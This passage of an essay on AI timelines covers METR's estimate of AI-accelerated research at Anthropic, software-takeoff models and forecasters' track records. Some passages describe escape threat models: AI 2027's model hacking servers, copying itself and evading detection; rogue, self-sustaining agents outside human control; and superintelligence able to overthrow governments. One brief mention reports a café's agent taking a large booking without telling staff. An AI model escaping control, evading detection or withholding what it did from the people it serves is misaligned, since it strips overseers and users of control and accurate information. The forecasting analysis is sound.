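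Anthropic's private estimates were similar. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company said publicly in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. The company's private report had a central estimate just below a factor of two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. Both estimates come from Anthropic's data, so METR's figure does not independently confirm the company's. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

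A company selling shares also has reasons to exaggerate. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, reported that some observers wondered whether Anthropic made its June claims to create excitement before its share offering. That suspicion applies less well to the August report, because METR concluded that the public version understated the acceleration.

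### Would the speed-up feed itself?

Doubling the pace of progress would bring the missing skills sooner, but the more dramatic forecasts depend on the pace continuing to rise. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that METR's result implies a far larger effect on researchers. Models improve through better software and more training compute. If the two had contributed equally and compute kept growing at its old rate, software would have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra allows for a software speedup of two to three times.

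Better software requires both labour and experiments. If these matter about equally, doubling the pace takes about four times as much labour, and tripling it takes about nine times as much. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research goes faster, so she thinks the current multiple may be about ten, close to the twelvefold gain Anthropic staff have informally reported. The number is very uncertain. Whatever it is, if each new discovery takes more work than the last, AI has to keep adding labour just to maintain the doubled pace.

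Models of a software-driven take-off ask whether it could add enough. They usually imagine that AI systems do all the research on a fixed supply of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, who then look for further improvements. Let $r$ be the number of times that software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then takes

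$$2^{1/r-1}$$

times as long as the one before. If $r$ is above one, the doublings come faster and faster. If it is below one, they slow down even though AI does all the work. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| $r$ | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for five doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 59 months |
| 1 | 1 | 30 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 24 months |
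| 2 | 0.71 | 17 months |

If $r$ is slightly above one, progress accelerates only gradually. With $r = 1.2$, a 32-fold gain in efficiency takes two years, only six months less than with $r = 1$. Forecasts of years of progress within months require a much higher $r$ or much faster initial progress.

Scarce computing makes the condition harder to meet. If effort depends on labour to the power 0.55 and the computing available for experiments stays the same, $r$ must exceed $1/0.55$, or about 1.8. But better software can reduce the computing each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. If that requirement fell as fast as the computing needed for a unit of AI labour, the threshold would return to one.

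Forethought, a research nonprofit that studies the effects of advanced AI, argued in 2025 that $r$ was somewhat more likely than not to start above one. It also expected researchers to get around a shortage of chips by running smaller experiments and choosing them better. Epoch AI has estimated returns to research for several kinds of software and found some above one and some below. Some of its researchers see computing as a more serious constraint, because an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, and large experiments won't need less computing if the leading models keep growing.

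The AI Futures Project combines labour and computing in a way Kwa describes as similar to Cobb-Douglas, so scarce computing slows research without stopping it. It also gives a large role to research taste, the ability to pick the experiments that teach the most. An AI system with better taste gets more out of the same chips, which can keep the feedback going even when more programmers would no longer help. Anthropic's comparison of next steps suggests that AI systems' taste is improving but was still well short of a good researcher's in April.

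*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR found nothing at Anthropic that seemed likely to stop progress from speeding up further. That counts against an immediate computing bottleneck, though Anthropic redacted the details. The finding doesn't determine the value of $r$, because chips, staff and AI help were all increasing together. Kwa notes that computing power was tripling every year. By Greenblatt's formula, that alone raises research input by a factor of about 1.6 a year, so a company could make rapid progress even if software feedback were too weak to sustain itself.

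### Which skills could improve first

Automated research should help most with skills that can be scored quickly and automatically, such as noticing silent faults. An automated researcher could break thousands of tools in different ways, train agents on them overnight, and test those agents on other faults the next morning. It could similarly improve steadiness over long runs, because a simulated year of running a business takes much less than a real one. Both approaches depend on how well the simulated problems match real ones.

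Measuring reliability takes many trials, but it need not take long if they run in parallel. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one action in 10,000 is fatal, a researcher needs about 30,000 independent actions without a fatal mistake. A thousand copies of an agent could each take 30 actions in an afternoon. This test would miss any failure that develops only after months of work, such as a program becoming impossible to maintain.

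Automated research would help less with judgment about slow problems. A company running 800 similar websites at once could compare two pricing methods in three months, a comparison that would take the recipe agent almost 200 years. But the company couldn't finish in three days, and testing any new pricing method the result suggested would take another three months. To build realistic simulated customers instead, it would have to know how real customers behave over three months.

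In continual learning, a researcher can check within hours whether a small network forgets old tasks when it learns new ones, so AI could try many remedies for forgetting. But finding out whether an agent still learns well after a year at work may take a year. A remedy that works in a small network may also turn out to fail in a large one, as happened with the method that Claude's agents found for supervising stronger models.

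The case for automated research is less certain if sound judgment or continual learning requires a new idea. Anthropic says it is unclear whether present training methods can produce the judgment needed to choose research directions. But it argues that major new ideas arrive years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, which it says Claude does well. This argument is good for gaps that many small improvements could close, but weaker for a deep limitation that requires one of those rare ideas. AI's recent mathematical proofs show that it can find new ideas when an exact test exists, so forgetting seems a more promising target than judgment.

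### A three-year gap with a one-year experiment

Suppose a missing skill would take three years to develop at the present speed of research. If all the work went twice as fast, it would take 18 months. But if one of the three years is a trial in which agents run real businesses, and nobody can shorten that trial, only the other two years of work shrink to one. The total is then two years, a speed-up of 1.5. This is Amdahl's law again, with $f = 2/3$.

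| Speed-up of the work that can go faster | No fixed experiment | With a one-year experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 months | 24 months |
| 5 | 7 months | 17 months |
| 10 | 4 months | 14 months |

Running the trial alongside other work could save time, but the total could not fall below 12 months. If the first trial failed and researchers needed a second, the total would rise to three years at a speed-up of two.

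A growing speed-up has a similar effect. If research ran twice as fast at first and the speed-up doubled every year, the gap would close in about a year without an experiment of fixed length, or in about 21 months with a one-year trial at the end.

METR's factor of two is the ratio of Anthropic's recent pace of progress to its pace before October 2025. A three-year estimate based on progress in 2026 already includes that acceleration, so the pace would have to double again to shorten the estimate to 18 months. An agent outside a company's control would have to wait longer, until a model whose weights it could obtain had the new skill. If open-weight models took another six months to catch up, the gap with the one-year trial would close for that agent after 30 months instead of 24.

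## What each side predicted and what evidence would change its view

How fast research will close these gaps is partly a matter of judgment, so it helps to know how accurate each camp's earlier judgments have been. Most of the forecasts that give a date are about benchmarks, revenue or automated research, though a few are about agents that could survive on their own.

### *AI 2027* and its revisions

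*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, depicts AI becoming a superhuman coder, then a superhuman AI researcher, then superintelligent, all within months in 2027. This was fast even by the team's own forecasts. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by a team member, Daniel Kokotajlo still thought 2027 was the most likely single year for an intelligence explosion, but his median had moved to 2028. Others on the team had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s.

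The scenario also covers self-sustaining agents in a passage set in January 2027. A fictional company's safety team finds that its newest model, if it escaped, might be able to hack into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection. The scenario leaves in doubt how well the model would do over the following weeks. That date is still a month away, but METR's Frontier Risk Report reached a similar finding about real models from early 2026, which could plausibly have started a rogue deployment but not defended one.

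In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) gives 70% to 90%, depending on the choice of measures. It also lists some misses. China had not merged its AI projects, the leading American companies were less secure than in the scenario, and responses to a survey question on how much the public cared about AI had barely changed.

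A critic quoted in Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data centre construction. By the group's own estimate, AI's speedup of software research had reached only 17% of the prediction. One of the forecasters replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario's prediction.

The speed-up from AI had been the measure furthest behind, but it is now the furthest ahead. In November, Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's study of Anthropic that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be otherwise, which put the measure five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Such a large swing within a year is probably due as much to the difficulty of estimating the speed-up as to a change in the speed-up itself.

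The forecasters' median estimates have also swung. In the table, an automated coder is an AI that a leading company would keep using for programming even if that meant dismissing all its software engineers.

| Forecast from | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion in 2028 | Superhuman coder in 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder in late 2029 | Automated coder in early 2032 |
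| Early 2026 | Automated coder in mid-2028 | Automated coder in mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less along the way. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reversed much of that delay, partly because METR's horizons were growing faster than the group had expected, and partly because Kokotajlo was so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he cut the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one.

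In August, Kokotajlo wrote that he was somewhat more confident because three methods of extrapolation had given him nearly the same date. Three months later, METR published its estimate of the speed-up. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. All the authors now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, and they put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

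The group deserves credit for publishing its errors, but these dates are not accurate to within a year. The latest revision relies heavily on a single report, and outsiders can't see much of the report's evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also asks why anyone needed METR's report to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months.

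### Two forecasters close to the evaluations

Ajeya Cotra published her forecasts for 2026 on January 14 in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. Her median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon by the end of the year was 24 hours, and she gave a one-in-five chance that it would exceed roughly 40 hours. By March 5, she thought this forecast was much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours.

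METR's November figure of about a working week is 1.7 times her first guess, and her second guess is 2.5 times METR's figure, so the forecast she abandoned is closer for now. The comparison isn't quite fair to her, because METR had moved to a suite with more open-ended tasks, and her March guess was about tasks like those in the old suite.

Cotra also named five things AI probably couldn't do by the end of 2026, and expected to be right about four of them. One was writing, from scratch, a paper good enough for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. AI's mathematical results this autumn have almost certainly refuted that prediction. Another was organising a wedding for 100 guests, including negotiating with caterers and photographers. That prediction may hold, since the Stockholm café's agent took a booking for 150 people and didn't tell the staff.

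Her list includes two forecasts about autonomy. She gave a 2.5% chance that "self-sufficient" AI would exist by the end of 2026, meaning AI systems that could survive and keep multiplying if every human died. They would have to repair their own machines and power supply. She gave a 0.5% chance that a population of AI systems would exist outside anyone's control and be able to withstand a determined effort by the US military to destroy it.

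Both are far more demanding than self-sustaining autonomy. The recipe agent would be self-sustaining if it paid its hosting bill, even if the hosting company still employed people to replace broken disks. AI that was self-sufficient in Cotra's sense could presumably be self-sustaining too, so her 2.5% works as a minimum for the chance she would have given self-sustaining autonomy. We can't tell from it how much higher that chance might have been.

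If the year ends without self-sufficient AI, that will be very weak evidence about whose forecast was better. Someone who gave self-sufficient AI a 20% chance would have put the probability of this outcome at 80%, and Cotra put it at 97.5%. The evidence would favour her forecast by a factor of only 1.2.

The disagreement is clearer over a longer period. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra said that self-sufficient AI was more likely than not within ten years, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee called that timeline "pretty unlikely". Cotra thought weaker milestones would be more useful for policy, such as how many people a given population of AI systems would need to sustain it, and whether those people would have to be experts.

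Ryan Greenblatt first revised his forecast in the opposite direction and later moved back. He had thought 2025 might bring very fast progress, with horizons of eight hours by the summer. When GPT-5's horizon turned out to be a little over two hours, he cut his probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%. He expected horizons to double about every 170 days over the next two years.

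At that pace, GPT-5's 137 minutes would have grown to about 15 hours by November 2026 and to a working week in the summer of 2027. METR reported a working week about eight months earlier than that. By then, Greenblatt had already changed his mind in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), putting the probability at just under 30%, slightly above his original estimate.

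On software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, he had expected agents' horizons to be about four times as long as on METR's suite, but they now seemed to be about twenty times as long. An agent working on such a task can write its own tests and keep correcting its program until it passes them, so it can usually recover from a bad decision along the way. In the same post, he reported as evidence against short timelines that agents' judgment was still poor in many fields and was improving substantially more slowly than their general abilities.

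### The sceptics' record

Andrej Karpathy told Patel in October 2025 that working agents were about a decade away. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that had helped with the timeline forecast for *AI 2027*, presented his reasons alongside its own prediction that superhuman coders would take about three times as long as its co-forecasters thought. Karpathy's forecast runs to about 2035, so it can't be shown wrong yet. But some of his evidence was soon out of date because, by his own later account, coding agents crossed a threshold two months after the interview. Better coding doesn't refute his separate point about continual learning.

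Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, was more clearly wrong. In July 2025, he called former Google head Eric Schmidt's prediction of rapid progress in mathematics "pure fantasy". In September 2026, an AI system solved a Millennium Prize problem.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's prediction is harder to test. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in the same month as *AI 2027*, argues that AI will change society in the way electricity and the internet did. This is a claim about how fast institutions adapt, so one model does little to confirm or refute it. When GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, some readers took this as support for the essay's view. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that these readers might not have understood that view. They held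 to their main claim in November 2026, when Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that human and organisational change would limit the pace of transformation more than AI's abilities would.

So far AI has had no large effect on output or employment, as forecasters with longer timelines expected. But most forecasters with shorter timelines expected that too, so it doesn't help much in choosing between the two views.

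Dwarkesh Patel has changed his mind the most. In a June 2025 essay, he gave even odds that AI could do his small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, including chasing people for missing invoices, and that it could learn on the job as easily as a person by 2032. Early in 2026, he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. Later that year, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he wrote that he expected it by 2030, possibly in 2027.

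Despite revising his forecast, Patel (2026) still holds in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that models lack basic learning abilities, that this makes them less productive, and that they are worse than people at almost everything. He says, for example, that GPT-6 can't be his video editor. AI's success in mathematics changed his forecast because he thinks AI research also has many results that a computer can check, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen. On his new view, AI with poor learning abilities can still do the research that removes the weakness, so someone can believe both that the limitation is deep and that timelines are short.

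### Eighteen months of forecasts

The broadest comparison of forecasts with outcomes is *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). In it, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, checked his own forecasts and those of several other groups against what had happened by October 2026.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the FrontierMath benchmark, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
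| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |
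| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of AI researchers) | September 2026 |

The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Todd suggests that when they promised something in six months, expecting it in six to eighteen would have worked well.

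The pattern is weaker for 2025 alone. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for that year's benchmarks were mostly close. For FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. Cotra overestimated nearly every benchmark for 2025 and badly underestimated revenue. People expected too little mainly when they looked further ahead. Todd says he did so because he was unsure whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between that trend and the slower one.

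None of these measures tracks autonomy. A computer can score the benchmarks, and the revenue comes from customers who mostly supervise the agents they pay for. Todd's results are a good reason to distrust forecasts of slow progress on tasks with quick, exact feedback. They give much less guidance on when an agent could keep a business running for a year, because nobody has a comparable series of forecasts and outcomes for that kind of task.

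One of Todd's mistakes was to expect a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. He gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a major open problem by the end of 2027. This mistake should still worry anyone who is confident that AI will take a long time to develop judgment.

### What each camp would count as evidence

Some forecasters have said in advance what would change their minds. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) calls his framework correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Greenblatt wrote in the title of a post, listed in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, that he would radically shorten his timelines if Mythos had really made Anthropic's employees four times as productive. In a spring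 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff put the multiple at about four, but Kwa's central estimate was only 2.5. By November, Cotra thought it might be about ten, which would satisfy Greenblatt's condition.

Kokotajlo follows something close to a rule for updating his forecast, in which he writes a detailed scenario, compares its pace with actual progress, and adjusts his dates to match. In August, progress at 75% of the scenario's pace implied an automated coder in mid-2027, and 60% would have implied early 2028.

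| Camp | Evidence it treats as decisive | Evidence it discounts, and why | What would change its view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-timeline forecasters | How much AI speeds up AI research | Agents' failures in ordinary jobs, because automated researchers could fix them | Stated: progress falling further behind the *AI 2027* scenario. Inferred: later measurements showing that the speed-up at Anthropic was a single jump |
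| Evaluators and forecasters close to them | Results on hard tasks, especially when a new model beats expectations | Exact horizons for the newest models, because few tasks are long enough; staff's reports of their own productivity, because people judge it poorly | Stated (Greenblatt): a real fourfold gain in productivity at Anthropic. Inferred: several generations of models with no gain on tasks that need judgment |
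| Sceptics | What happens to work and organisations outside the AI companies | Benchmark scores and the share of tasks that AI performs, because people still do the work between tasks | Stated (Narayanan): a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement. Inferred: agents that run real businesses for a year with no rescues |

In September Anthropic published a chart of how much of its research Claude was leading. According to Patel, the share rose from under 1% in February to more than 26% in August. In a note on the chart, Narayanan made the sceptics' case that handing a task to AI is not the same as automating it, that automating tasks is not the same as automating a whole process, and that even an automated process might not speed up progress. He pointed to software companies where AI now writes nearly all the code. They still need engineers, they release new versions only moderately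 faster, and it isn't clear that users are better off.

He predicts that even automating 100% of the tasks in most office jobs would cause no sudden change, because people would do whatever was too hard to specify as a task. His team's tests show that agents doing open-ended research lack creativity and judgment. This favours his side, but he doesn't rely on it because developers might soon fix these weaknesses.

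Agents can sustain themselves only if they can do the work between tasks. On the recipe site, they would have to notice that the backups were empty and decide when to look for a cheaper host. If Narayanan is right that this work stays with people, agents could perform every task in Todd's table and still be unable to run the site. If agents ran the site unattended for a year, that would be strong evidence against Narayanan's prediction, even if it had no effect on the wider economy.

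The next two years will test some of these views directly, but perhaps less decisively than people expect. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Suppose he means 60%, and an onlooker starts out trusting the two men equally. The onlooker should still take both seriously afterward, favoring Erdil by two to one if there is no explosion before 2029 and Kokotajlo by three to one if there is.

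For 2027, Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil, whose median for full automation is 2040, expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

### Where the camps talk past each other

The length of task an agent can complete depends on how reliably it must succeed. Greenblatt predicted that by the end of 2026, agents would have an even chance of completing software tasks that take a person years or even decades, provided the results were easy to check and the work needed few new ideas. For a 90% chance of success on the same kind of task, he thought the length would be more like hours or days. A forecaster interested in what AI can do in principle and a sceptic interested in dependable operation can therefore quote very different figures for the same agent and both be correct. The required success rate also affects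 Naam's comparison of benchmarks with company records, though less strongly, with larger ratios at 80% success than at 50%. For the recipe agent, the 90% estimate matters more wherever a failure is fatal, while the 50% estimate matters more wherever it can try again.

The camps also have different models in mind. When the AI Futures Project forecasts a superhuman researcher, it means the leading company's best system, which may not have been released. An agent on its own would have to wait for weights it could obtain and afford to run. In its August update, the group put the best Chinese models, many of which are open, about four months behind on Epoch AI's index and thought the true gap was probably larger. Theft could shorten the wait. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for such a system and perhaps its weights, but an agent could use them only if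 China published them or ran the agent itself.

People also use "timelines" for very different events. Mowshowitz lists six, from the first AI system with a particular ability to the death of every human. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Patel reports that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. That forecast is about power, and it could come true even if every such system still ran in its developer's data centre and people paid for the electricity.

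The date of the first self-sustaining agent could badly mislead people. Suppose that in 2028 a thousand people each release an agent with a little money, and each agent has a 1% chance of lasting a year. About ten would last, and the chance that at least one does is above 99.99%. A forecaster who had predicted that an agent would support itself for a year would be right. But a sceptic who had predicted that the agents would die out would also be right if, on average, each set up fewer than one working replacement before it stopped.
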